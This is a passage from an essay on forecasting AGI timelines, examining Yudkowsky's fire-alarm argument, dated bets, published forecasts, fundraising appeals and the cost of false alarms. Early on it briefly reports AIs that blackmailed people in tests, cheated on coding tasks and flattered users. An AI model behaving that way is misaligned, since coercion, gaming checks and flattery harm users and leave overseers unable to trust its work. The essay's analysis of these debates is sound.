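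The essay also calls Yudkowsky and Soares's theory unfalsifiable while arguing that the evidence points against it, and these complaints are hard to reconcile. An online supplement to the book lists AIs that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks and flattered users, and presents this behavior as what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human failings, so the evidence points the other way. But if evidence can count against the theory, it is falsifiable. Their more careful complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares always explain new evidence after the fact and never say beforehand what would surprise them. That complaint is about how the two argue, and they could answer it by making predictions.

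S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's Essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* responds to that essay almost line by line. One of S.K.'s replies is that no existing model could survive without people or take over, so a model with harmful aims would gain nothing by trying, and its good behaviour therefore proves little. This is reasonable, but it also means that there can't be reassuring evidence until models are dangerous, which was the critics' complaint. S.K.'s better example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that developed an obsession with spirals. Hardly anyone would call that a human drive, and it is evidence from a weak system, which the critics had asked for.

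S.K. also points out that a 20% chance of genocide would be reason enough not to build such an AI, even if the other 80% were utopia. A claim of 20% risk is much easier to defend than a claim of near-certain extinction. It is also harder to refute, because it takes a longer record of good behaviour before 20% looks too high.

Other defenders say that a prediction can only test one theory against another. People who expected powerful AI and disaster have predicted events better than people who expected neither, but no better than people who expected powerful AI without disaster, because both of those groups predicted what has happened so far. By this reasoning, the optimists' view is just as untested. This is a good answer to optimists who claim that events have proved them right, but it doesn't justify near-certainty on either side.

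Critics say that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can also tell people where to look for the asteroid beforehand. Defenders reply that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than its course. If a radioactive atom has a half-life of one minute, nobody knows when it will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Physicists can predict this because they have measured the half-life by observing huge numbers of atoms, just as the engineers know the rate of earthquakes from their records.

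### What would make you less worried?

We can check whether someone treats her own belief as testable by looking at how she responds when an event that would have made her more worried doesn't happen. She should become less worried, because her present probability is an average of the probabilities she would have after each outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

AlphaGo is a good example because Yudkowsky bet against it. In a comment on Caplan (2017), he said he had lost thousands of dollars on its 2016 match with the Go champion Lee Sedol. He wrote in his 2017 essay that AlphaGo had convinced him that the human brain's general learning ability was less impressive, and easier to reproduce, than he had thought. Suppose he had given AlphaGo a 30% chance of winning and AGI within twenty years a 20% chance, and the win raised his AGI estimate to 34%. A loss would then have had to lower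 it to 14%, since 0.3 × 34% + 0.7 × 14% = 20%.

Someone who can list a dozen events that would shorten her timeline but none that would lengthen it is making a mistake. So is a sceptic who explains every AI success by saying the task was easy and can't name a success that would count as evidence.

### Russell's answer

In December 2025 MIT Technology Review published interviews with people who worry about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Helen Toner and Stuart Russell. The interviews were part of a package of articles correcting hype about AI, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, by the journalist who conducted them. Russell responded to the suggestion that the worriers had cried wolf by saying that their case isn't about imminence.

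He is entitled to say this, because his own timeline was long and his spaceship example doesn't depend on a near date. If 2027 or 2030 passes without AGI, that won't prove him wrong.

But not everyone who shares his concern can use the same defence. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) quotes Soares as saying that "we've run out of time" to set up adequate safeguards. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said we were "two years away from something we could lose control over".

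Tegmark's two years end in August 2027, but it will be hard to prove him wrong because he said only that we "could" lose control. Soares gave no date, but he implied a short wait. If AGI arrives in 2045, there will have been twenty more years to build safeguards. Someone who repeats Soares's warning to make people hurry can't then use Russell's answer when nothing has happened.

### Testing a rate

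A forecaster can be tested without naming a specific year for AGI if she gives a probability for each year. Each year that passes without AGI then counts a little against her forecast, and it counts more the higher the probability she gave that year.

Suppose that in 2017 two people agreed with everything Yudkowsky wrote about alarms, but one gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and the other gave it 2%. Nine years have since passed without AGI, leaving aside the claim that it is already here. The first person's forecast gave that outcome a probability of 0.90⁹, or about 39%, and the second's gave it 0.98⁹, or about 83%. The outcome was therefore about 2.2 times as likely under the 2% forecast. An observer who trusted both forecasts equally in 2017 should now be about 32% confident in the first and 68% in the second.

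The test works, but slowly. The 10% forecast would fall behind by a factor of 20 only after 35 years without AGI. If the two forecasts had been 2% and 0.5%, the lower one would need about 46 years without AGI to get ahead by even a factor of two.

Longer periods provide a more severe test, which partly answers the objection about 1960. Suppose someone in 1960 gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year and never changed that estimate. The 66 years since then without AGI would be about 280 times more likely under a 2% yearly forecast. They would discredit the 10% estimate, but not the argument about alarms. A 2% forecast made in 1960 would still be plausible, because it implied a 26% chance of getting this far without AGI.

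The absence of AGI is only part of the evidence. AI has also improved enormously since 2017, and rapid progress is more likely if AGI is close. If this progress was three times as likely under the 10% forecast as under the 2% forecast, the combined evidence would favour the 10% forecast by a factor of about 1.4. But the factor of three is a judgement, and the two forecasters would probably disagree about it, whereas anyone can check the factor of 2.2 from the absence of AGI.

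A forecaster can also avoid the test by starting over each year. If she gives AGI a 10% chance every January and throws away last year's forecast, the years without AGI never seem to count against her. Testing her record requires someone to keep the old forecasts.

### The end-of-the-world bet

Yudkowsky has one forecast on record with a firm date. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid him $100 as part of a bet. Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that doesn't share human goals hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky received his money first because nobody could collect winnings after the end of the world. Under Caplan's terms, he wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth".

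We can learn very little from the bet about what Yudkowsky believed, even though it looks like a prediction of doom by 2030. Caplan saw it mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year, the rate at which $100 doubles in 13 years. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked how it differed from any other loan.

If p is the probability that AI ends the world before the bet's deadline and r is the real interest rate at which Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow, he breaks even when 100 = 200 × (1 − p) / (1 + r)¹³. For the bet to be worth taking, p has to be at least 50% at an interest rate of zero, 35% at 2%, and 17% at 4%. At 5.5%, the bet is a fair loan even for someone who is sure the world won't end.

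Yudkowsky had another reason for making the bet. Caplan had a perfect betting record and Yudkowsky had just lost two large bets, so Yudkowsky half-jokingly arranged for Caplan to win only if the world survived. He said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance" on his part, though he added that surviving until 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. If he loses, as most people expect, it will be because AGI did not arrive and kill everybody within 13 years. That will be little evidence about whether AGI will arrive in 2035, or what it will do then.

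For years nobody else wanted the pessimist's side. Caplan, in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, eventually announced a second taker, Greg Colburn.

A less well-known bet concerns whether unaligned superintelligence would destroy the world, rather than when it will arrive. One of Caplan's readers claimed to have paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. In return, Yudkowsky would pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligence and the world survived. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below 1%. The bet has no deadline, so he can't lose it by expecting superintelligence too early, but he could lose it by being wrong about what an unaligned one would do.

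### Named years and published distributions

Dario Amodei took a much bigger risk of being wrong about timing when he named 2026 or 2027 for his "country of geniuses", and 2030 as almost certainly the latest date. If "almost certainly" means 95%, then the 2% forecaster gave a miss at the end of 2030 about 18 times the probability he did. The 10% forecaster would take 34 years to fall that far behind the 2% forecaster. People might still disagree about whether AI had met Amodei's description.

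Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Most people, especially superforecasters, had expected too little progress. The heads of AI companies had mostly expected slightly too much, and what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. So it would be fairly normal for Amodei to miss a date, but not by ten years.

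Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, publishes full probability distributions and revises them in public. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers took the year as a firm prediction. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 had been the most likely single year and that their median dates were somewhat later. After news reports about their revisions, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) corrected further misunderstandings in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

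Their later forecasts use more precise milestones. An "automated coder" exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than give up using AI to write software. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. The main forecasts, from Kokotajlo or his team, were these:

| Made in | Milestone | Forecast |
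|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI | Most likely year 2027, median somewhat later |
| Around January 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| Early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all mental work | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027 |

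The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo has revised his dates in both directions, moving them about a year later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026.

His team also checks its predictions before the final date arrives. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. This is a real test, and they partly failed it, though they chose the measures and did the grading themselves.

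Their methods have changed too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted "huge weaknesses" in how they had predicted the automated coder. They had extrapolated the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, without knowing what length would be enough, or whether any would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

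The newest forecast is the easiest to test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. They calculated that AI's contribution to that speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and all of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If that means a 60% probability and none appears by the end of that year, the evidence would favor someone who had ruled it out over them by a factor of 2.5. That result, in little more than a year, would count against their forecast more heavily than nine years without AGI have counted against the 10% forecast.

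They make an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is sensible, but it could become an excuse unless they say beforehand what counts as substantial. Anthropic's recent six-week delay shouldn't count, since by the team's own estimate it barely postpones dangerous capabilities.

Yudkowsky and Soares have committed themselves to much less. The title of their book gives a condition, that somebody builds superintelligence, but no date. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleagues separately gave a loose range in 2025, and by that range they will have some explaining to do if AI that outperforms every human hasn't arrived by 2045, though the book's central claim could still be true.

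### Should everyone calm down in 2028?

In 2025 a contributor to an online forum where many people discuss AI risk proposed that if nothing drastic had happened by 2028, people there should ease off and consider whether they had been misjudging the danger. The contributor suspected that predictions of doom spread partly because they are frightening, and that some people find them compelling for reasons in their own past unrelated to AI.

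One reader objected that 2028 was far too early. Most people the reader knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037. The reader estimated that about 80% of recorded predictions gave no reason to change course in 2028. The proposer hadn't known this because they had mostly heard people worry about the next few years.

Another reader suggested 2032 or perhaps 2034. AI companies have made much of their progress by spending ever more on computing power, and this reader expected growth in that spending to slow substantially by about 2030 unless AI had transformed the world by then. If it slowed, a few more years without AGI would be a good reason to expect a long wait. The reader also doubted that a single checkpoint was much use, because people should be changing their minds a lot over the next five years.

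Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast shows how much the choice of date matters. He gave a 28% chance of AI as good as top experts by January 2029, when the current US presidential term ends, and 63% by January 2033. If that AI hasn't arrived by January 2029, someone who had ruled out its arrival by then will have given that outcome only 1.4 times the probability he did. For January 2033, the ratio would be 2.7. If the AI still hasn't arrived, people who hold his view should be a little less confident in 2029 and a good deal less confident in 2033.

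The proposer found the later dates frustrating. If people were mistaken, another decade would mean a lot of pointless suffering and wasted talent, and the proposer suspected that putting off the test might be part of the mistake. That worry is fair about anyone who moves the checkpoint when it gets close. People can guard against this by writing down now what probability they would give in 2029 and in 2033 if AGI still hadn't arrived.

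The best checkpoint also depends on whose forecast it tests. When the proposal appeared, 2028 was too early to test nearly anyone's forecast. Since November 2026 it has been about right for Kokotajlo and his team, who now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers before 2028 begins.

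## How is the argument used to recruit people and raise money?

People who raise money for AI safety or recruit researchers to it have to make their case now, to listeners who can't check it. They can't wait until 2028 or 2033 to learn whose predicted dates for AGI were right. Critics suspect that the no-fire-alarm argument is too convenient for them, because it supports giving money in any year.

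### Saying "later"

Yudkowsky based part of the argument on the behavior of MIRI's would-be donors, who quite often kept saying they planned to give "next year". He concluded that saying "later" is addictive, and he expected researchers who postponed alignment work to keep postponing it.

His observation has another possible explanation. Suppose half of the people who say "next year" mean it and give, and the other half never will. A year later, everyone still saying "next year" belongs to the second half. A fundraiser will then know many people who keep postponing, even if postponing made none of them less likely to give. Someone who has said "next year" only once may well give, though someone who has said it three years running probably won't.

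Yudkowsky advised students to give about five dollars every three months, and never to give the same amount or to the same organisation twice in a row, so that they would get used to reconsidering their choices. That comes to about $20 a year, and MIRI could expect only part of it. This is a weak fundraising pitch, which counts in its favour. The essay's closing list of resources includes a job board, a fellowship, a call for research proposals, workshops and reading lists, but no donation page, so Yudkowsky was recruiting more than he was raising money.

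MIRI then opened a newsletter with the essay, and the same issue announced a $100,000 grant and mentioned the upcoming December fundraiser. The newsletter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that people would stay about as uncertain as they were until very near the end, and his warning that they could either act despite this or not act. Between those passages, the editor used an ellipsis to cut his disclaimer that he didn't mean "we know that AGI is imminent". The editor may have done this only to save space, and readers could still learn from the extract that it was hard to guess how long AGI would take. But subscribers who read only the extract were pressed to act and didn't see the disclaimer.

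### What readers took from it

One reader thanked Yudkowsky and said they had been waiting for warning signs but would probably stop waiting, which is the change the argument supports. Another said the essay had raised their probability of short timelines from "very low to plausible" and made them feel a bit more urgency, although it doesn't estimate when AGI will arrive. A third, defending the essay against Sarah Constantin, thought her only real disagreement might be with Yudkowsky "vaguely implying a shorter timeline". These three people chose to comment, and nobody has measured how many readers the essay persuaded or what it persuaded them of.

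The second reader need not have made a mistake. Suppose that before hearing any expert's opinion, she gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving within fifteen years. She also assumes that experts are ten times as likely to dismiss the idea when AGI is far off as when it is near, so their dismissal lowers her estimate to about 1%. If the essay convinces her that experts dismiss AGI just as readily when it is near, their dismissal is no evidence either way, and her estimate returns from very low to a plausible 10%. The argument can't raise it above 10%, so a reader who came away thinking that AGI was probably near got that belief from something else.

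Constantin herself distrusted the talk of urgency and asked whether it is ever true that a person "should feel a certain way". It is easier to argue about whether the chance is 1% or 10% than to argue with a feeling.

### From "could be soon" to "is soon"

Critics fear a slide from a modest claim to a strong one, which goes like this:

1. A speaker argues that nobody can rule out AGI within five years.
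2. The audience hears that AGI will probably arrive within five years. All the speaker's examples are of inventions that came sooner than experts expected, and she wants people to act today.
3. Some of them give money or change careers on that basis.
4. A sceptic asks for evidence that AGI is near. The speaker answers that she only said nobody could rule it out.
5. The sceptic can't dispute that and goes away, and the speaker gives the same talk to the next audience.

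Philosophers call it a motte-and-bailey when a speaker promotes a strong claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged. Here the strong claim is that AGI is more likely than not to arrive within five years, and the weaker one is that nobody can rule it out. A 2% chance each year gives AGI roughly a 10% chance of arriving within five years, which is enough to support the weaker claim. The strong claim requires a chance of about 13% a year. The audience may therefore be acting on a yearly chance more than six times the one the speaker would defend.

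People can get the impression that AGI is close without anyone being dishonest. A contributor to a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers, expected AGI later than many people there. The contributor noticed that colleagues outside the field often came away from media coverage thinking it was close. Geoffrey Hinton had spoken of five to twenty years, sometimes with caveats, but those colleagues didn't always hear the caveats. Similarly, many readers of the *AI 2027* scenario took the year in its title as a firm prediction. One defender of the title thought the alternatives would have drawn less attention. That is probably true, and it shows why careful people end up using less careful titles.

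Sceptics can also switch between a weak claim and a stronger one. "Nobody knows when AGI will come" is easy to defend, but an audience that would rather not worry will hear "it's a long way off". If someone then points to rapid progress, the sceptic can reply that they only said nobody knows.

### Appeals for money

In its December 2017 fundraiser, MIRI (2017) announced that it was branching out into new research and referred readers to the essay by name, along with a strategy update, for "more on our new views". It wanted to hire around ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers, and expected its budget to grow from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019.

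MIRI's fundraising appeal gives no date for AGI. The closest it comes is a conditional remark about a significant chance of catastrophe "over the next few decades". MIRI based its three targets, from $625,000 to $1.25 million, on how fast it could hire while keeping enough money in the bank for eighteen months. It also suggested that this might be a better year than usual for long-standing supporters to fund other projects, though it knew of no better use for extra money than MIRI.

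The fundraiser brought in $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the top target, according to MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Of this, $763,970 was a single gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and another $300,000 came from poker players who had offered to match donations. Together these made up more than 40% of the total. MIRI's summer fundraiser two years earlier had raised $631,957 from 263 people, so the amount raised roughly quadrupled while the number of donors grew by about a third. The increase seems to have come more from a few large gifts than from many new donors persuaded by the essay.

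MIRI's other appeals stress urgency without using the argument about alarms. When Soares (2015), then its executive director, launched that summer's fundraiser, he wrote, "This is a critical moment in the field of AI." Ten years later MIRI (2025) told donors that "the next few years may be an especially important window of opportunity". Both statements could be true, but a donor who reads both learns little about how urgent either period was. The later appeal does give some reasons, mostly political ones. MIRI said that its conversations with policymakers had become more productive within a year, and that members of the US Congress had told it the book by Yudkowsky and Soares had influenced their thinking.

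The amount MIRI asked for in 2025 didn't depend on a date for AGI either. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, wanted two years' spending in reserve, and had $10 million, leaving a $6 million gap. It raised just over $1.8 million and secured all the matching funds on offer. In the same appeal, MIRI described its work since about 2022 as "raising an alarm". MIRI had promoted the essay in which Yudkowsky said no alarm would ever come, and it now spends much of its budget trying to create one.

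One fundraising page for MIRI on a donation website said that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist, had signed a warning that superintelligence "could cause human extinction within the next decade". The extinction statement that both men signed in 2023 gives no date, and adding one makes a donation seem much more urgent.

Campaigners sometimes dismiss the question of dates. Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which lobbies and protests for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she wrote that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was "too high and too close". She argued that most new forecasts shouldn't change anyone's plans, and that a plan that every small update can upset is probably too finicky to be worth working on. Her point about small updates is sound, but "too close" is itself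 a claim about timing, which her case wouldn't need if the date didn't matter to it.

### "The AI Timelines Scam"

*The AI Timelines Scam*, a 2019 essay by Jessica Taylor, makes the best-known accusation that short timelines serve the people who promote them. Taylor had worked in the field, as lead author of one of the three research agendas Yudkowsky had recommended in 2017. Her essay begins with an unnamed AI organisation that said AGI was probably coming within twenty years, but kept many of its reasons secret because publishing them might help somebody build AGI sooner. Taylor's colleague called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

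Yudkowsky's argument is public, which makes it importantly different from a claim based on secret evidence. But an outsider who is told that no clear evidence will ever appear is in a similar position to one who is told that the evidence is secret, because neither has any evidence to check.

Taylor's explanation was mostly about incentives. A project that promises AGI soon can justify a bigger budget than one that promises it in a century. Her example was the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who predicted in 2009 that he could simulate a human brain within ten years. He then founded the Human Brain Project, a huge European research programme that fell far short of that goal. Fear of rivals can also bring in money. When Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers in 1982, some American computer scientists exaggerated the threat to get more funding from their own government,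 as colleagues later admitted privately to the *New York Times*.

Taylor also thought the field punished doubters. AI researchers at MIT didn't dare to be seen having lunch with Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised their methods in the 1960s. When the psychologist Gary Marcus criticised deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, some researchers replied that he should offer a solution of his own. She pointed out that if everyone accepts that rule, only people with a new route to AGI may criticise the old one, so criticism can never make AGI look further away.

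Taylor thought most people were deceiving themselves rather than consciously lying, and she did not claim to be certain that AGI wouldn't arrive within twenty years. One reader objected that "scam" is the wrong word for honest reports of biased reasoning, and that she switched between that meaning and the usual one. Another worried that her own essay would turn out to be a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer defends a bold claim by retreating to a modest one. The claim that technology executives' forecasts are inflated is much easier to believe than the claim that researchers never have good reasons for secrecy.

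Several replies argued that researchers instead had an incentive to say AGI was far off. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, three of the most prominent deep learning researchers, had all said so publicly. Many researchers remembered earlier slumps in funding and feared that hype would cause another. A researcher who says that AGI is remote, but that today's AI will transform industry, gets most of the prestige while avoiding awkward questions about danger. Taylor had quoted Zachary Lipton, a professor, as one of Marcus's critics. He agreed with much of her essay but said she had quoted him slightly out of context, and she added a note to say so.

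Another reader described how short timelines could arise without self-interest. Someone who spends most of her time planning for AGI in 2028, only as a hedge, may start to talk as though she expects it then. A reply suggested estimating how likely each outcome is before considering how bad it would be.

The most useful suggestion was that a forecaster who can't reveal her technical reasons can still publish her probabilities and estimate how much of her view rests on those reasons. Outsiders who don't trust her can then discount that part.

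Taylor showed that some people gain from short timelines, but not that this pressure was stronger than the opposite one, and later events have counted against her conclusion. She was alarmed that 73% of technology executives in one survey expected AGI within ten years, or by 2029, which few people would now call absurd. Whatever their motives, the boosters of 2019 were right that people underrated AI. One reader returned to the discussion six years later and admitted having been "way too bearish" about AI's practical effects.

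### The alarm that someone tried to pull

Three years after Taylor's essay, a forum post tried to raise an alarm about AGI within the effective altruism movement. *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) responded to two developments in early April 2022: Google announced PaLM, a large language model, and other researchers published striking results on robots controlled by language models. The post gave a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. It urged the movement to switch to persuading AI experts, and through them the major laboratories, to accept limits on computing power.

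Early comments on the post quote a stronger version of the claim, in which it was "quite likely" that a fast takeoff had begun and that AGI was two to five years away. The author explained that they had misused the term "fast takeoff", which usually means AI rapidly improving itself. The author did weaken the claim when readers challenged it, as critics of the slide would expect, but did so openly and attached a probability to the new version, which made it harder to weaken the claim again.

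Other replies raised problems that the probability didn't solve:

- Readers asked what justified such a large change of mind, and one argued that if time was this short, the whole movement needed to see the evidence. The author replied "Fair enough", but called the answer "a bit of an infohazard", meaning information that could do harm if it spread, and gave only hints.
- Another feared that the movement would spend its credibility and achieve nothing, because "there's no plan stated in the post".
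- A third expected a successful alarm to produce hasty bans and a transfer of power to government agencies, instead of careful work on safety.

The author had written that crying wolf "isn't really a thing here", because AI's effects on society would be obvious within three years even if nothing terrible had happened. One reader replied, "Crying wolf is always a thing," and argued that plenty of inventions affect society, which is very different from a 30% chance of catastrophe. The reader said that counting any large effect as a success would give the author "baseball fields worth of wiggle room".

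On 10 April the author retracted the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived", and said it had lacked clear goals. They kept their estimate of how soon AGI might arrive, but no longer thought that sounding an alarm would produce a calculated, concerted effort. They also doubted that AGI built this way would rapidly improve itself, which had been the main reason for alarm. The author then accepted the bet that Barnett and Besiroglu had offered in reply to the post, and the two sceptics later conceded it.

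Three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right and its critics wrong, since the people who bet against it had lost. That is fair about the speed of progress, but it doesn't answer the people who had asked what anyone was supposed to do in response to the alarm. The author could be right about how little time was left and also right to withdraw a call to action that had no plan behind it.

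### Who gains from which date

The author had wondered whether Holden Karnofsky, a leading grant-maker in effective altruism, was the person to raise the alarm. A reader pointed out that Karnofsky's wife was the president of Anthropic, and that he had described his own conflict of interest as about as large as possible. It isn't obvious which way this would bias him, because a belief that AGI is near raises the value of an AI company, but an alarm might lead governments to restrict the company.

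Most other participants in the debate also have something to gain. AI companies attract investors and staff by saying that AGI is close. Charities and university institutes benefit when people think a technology is dangerous and that they need expert guidance. Companies that would rather avoid regulation and researchers who want to get on with their work benefit when people think the danger is remote. Critics of hype can build careers on their criticism.

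Yudkowsky has made an accusation similar to Taylor's, but about long timelines. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, had reached wrongly long timelines through bad reasoning, and that these beliefs had controlled where money went. He said that as late as 2020 its position seemed to centre on an estimate that AGI was about thirty years away. He asked readers to prove him wrong before he developed the charge further. Yudkowsky has an interest in the matter, because MIRI competed for that money and received some of it, including $1.25 million in October 2017, the month of his essay on alarms.

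A person's claim is weaker evidence when they have an interest in making it, but that doesn't make it false. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near, meaning within ten years. A disinterested expert has a 90% chance of saying AGI is near if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't, so hearing her say so should raise the listener's estimate to 33%. A fundraiser has a 90% chance of saying it if AGI is near and a 60% chance if it isn't, so hearing it from him should raise the estimate only to 14%. If he would say it regardless, the estimate should stay at 10%. His interest also has no bearing on whether his arguments are sound.

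In 2015, the journalist Dylan Matthews warned that speculation about AI was distracting effective altruists from better causes. According to a summary of his 2026 essay, *The AI people have been right a lot*, he now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. He cites people from that movement whose predictions for 2025, made at the end of 2024, were very accurate. Because he picked out forecasters who did well, these examples don't show how accurate the movement's forecasters were overall, but they do show that people who are paid to worry about AI can be right about it.

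### Testing an appeal

Nearly everyone has an interest, so it is more useful to examine the appeal than the speaker's motives. An appeal can slide from "AGI could arrive without warning" to "AGI is coming soon" because the audience doesn't know how likely the speaker thinks AGI is within any given period. An honest appeal therefore states a probability and a date. It also says what would make the matter less urgent, because a speaker who hasn't agreed beforehand what would count against her can retreat to the weaker claim when challenged. Since the audience may still hear "soon", an honest appeal asks for something that would be worth doing even if AGI came late.

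Four appeals compare as follows:

| Appeal | Probability and period | What would lower the urgency | Worth doing if AGI is late? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's essay, 2017 | None | Another slump in AI would suggest longer timelines | Yes: small gifts and a few hours' thought |
| MIRI's fundraiser, 2017 | None | Not stated | Mostly: hiring researchers over two years |
| The retracted post, 2022 | More than 30% within three to seven years | Not stated | Doubtful: an emergency campaign within weeks or months |
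| MIRI's fundraiser, 2025 | None | Not stated | Mostly: public education and work on a treaty |

The retracted post is the only one of the four that includes a probability, and it also contains the request that depended most on an early date. MIRI's requests suit a wide range of dates, but it didn't tell donors how likely it thought each date was. It could fix this with one sentence like a commenter's paraphrase of *AI 2027*, which said that transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027, perhaps a hundred times what most people assumed, and was therefore worth planning for. Readers could not mistake that for a prediction that AI would transform the world by 2027.

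The end date of a bet can make a bettor's timeline look shorter than it is. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a bet that runs to the end of 2027, in which Colbourn took the pessimist's side. He explained that he would have been more comfortable with five years, but made an exception on the date so that the bet would happen.

These tests catch vagueness, not error. A scrupulous appeal can still contain a badly mistaken probability.

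The same standards apply to people who ask others not to act. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* makes a dated prediction that anyone can check, which many sceptics do not. But some of its supporting points, such as the millenarian tone of talk about AGI, are poor evidence about what machines will be able to do. Sceptics should also say how likely they think early AGI is and what would change their minds, and they should recommend a course that would not be disastrous if AGI came early.

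## What does an early warning cost if AGI comes late?

People who ask others to act now should also consider what happens if AGI comes late. Yudkowsky's essay is almost entirely about the danger of starting too late. If AGI is still decades away, people who warned that it was close may lose the public's trust, and their listeners may have put money and years of work into the wrong things. Some of them will also have needlessly lived in a state of emergency.

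### The backlash expected in 2028

In 2023 a contributor to a forum for effective altruists worried that warnings about AI had succeeded too soon. Eminent scientists and company heads had just signed the extinction statement, and political leaders were promising to look into the danger. The contributor thought AI that could threaten humanity was most likely more than ten years away, and feared that if 2028 arrived without a catastrophe, the alarm of 2023 would look silly and the politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed. Hardly anyone would want to hear about the danger again, even though it might only then be getting close.

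One reader replied that few people would think the worriers had cried wolf, because AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033 and would matter more obviously than it had in 2023. The contributor called this a strong counter-argument. Another reader disagreed and expected people who benefited from AI and saw no large-scale harm to accuse the "doomers" of slowing down something wonderful.

So far the first reader has been closer to the truth. Three years later, AI matters far more, and governments are paying it more attention, as the White House accord shows. But 2028 hasn't come yet, and both readers could prove right, because people can think a technology is important without thinking it's dangerous.

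Another comment pointed out that campaigners against nuclear war and climate change have held the public's attention for decades, although their worst cases haven't happened. That is encouraging, but these examples include only movements that people still remember. Nobody in the discussion knew of a systematic history that also covered movements the public gave up on.

### Have the worriers already cried wolf?

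In 2025 another contributor to the forum investigated the common accusation that AI safety advocates have already raised false alarms. None of the accusations the writer had collected cited a specific failed prediction. The writer also asked for examples on Twitter and didn't get one, though fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of the writer's followers were already sympathetic.

The appeal turned up some proposals that looked too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, recommended tough rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, arguing that such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Companies had already released larger models. Proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster, as the writer insisted, but the public takes a threshold as the point where danger begins, and when models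 pass it harmlessly, the next threshold becomes harder to defend.

The writer also accepted that it will be fair to say the safety movement cried wolf if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared within ten years at most.

A warning that helps prevent a disaster can also look like a false alarm. Programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits, and when 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded that the fear had been foolish. The same could happen with AGI if precautions succeed. But the programmers could point to the faults they had repaired. People who say that their warnings prevented an AI disaster will need similar evidence, because otherwise they could claim credit for any decade without a disaster.

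### How quickly trust wears out

*How much should the ideal person*, a blog post on the fable of the boy and the wolf, argues that people should expect many false alarms. If a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm, raising up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack is worthwhile. Someone who warns of severe but unlikely dangers should therefore usually turn out to be wrong. The post recommends scoring people's predictions over time instead of denouncing them for each danger that fails to appear.

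This calculation assumes the villagers keep coming. If each false alarm makes 1% of those who still respond stop for good, 37% will still come after 99 false alarms. If it makes 5% stop, fewer than one in a hundred will. The case for warning early therefore depends partly on how quickly people stop listening, which researchers have tried to measure for tornado warnings.

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%.

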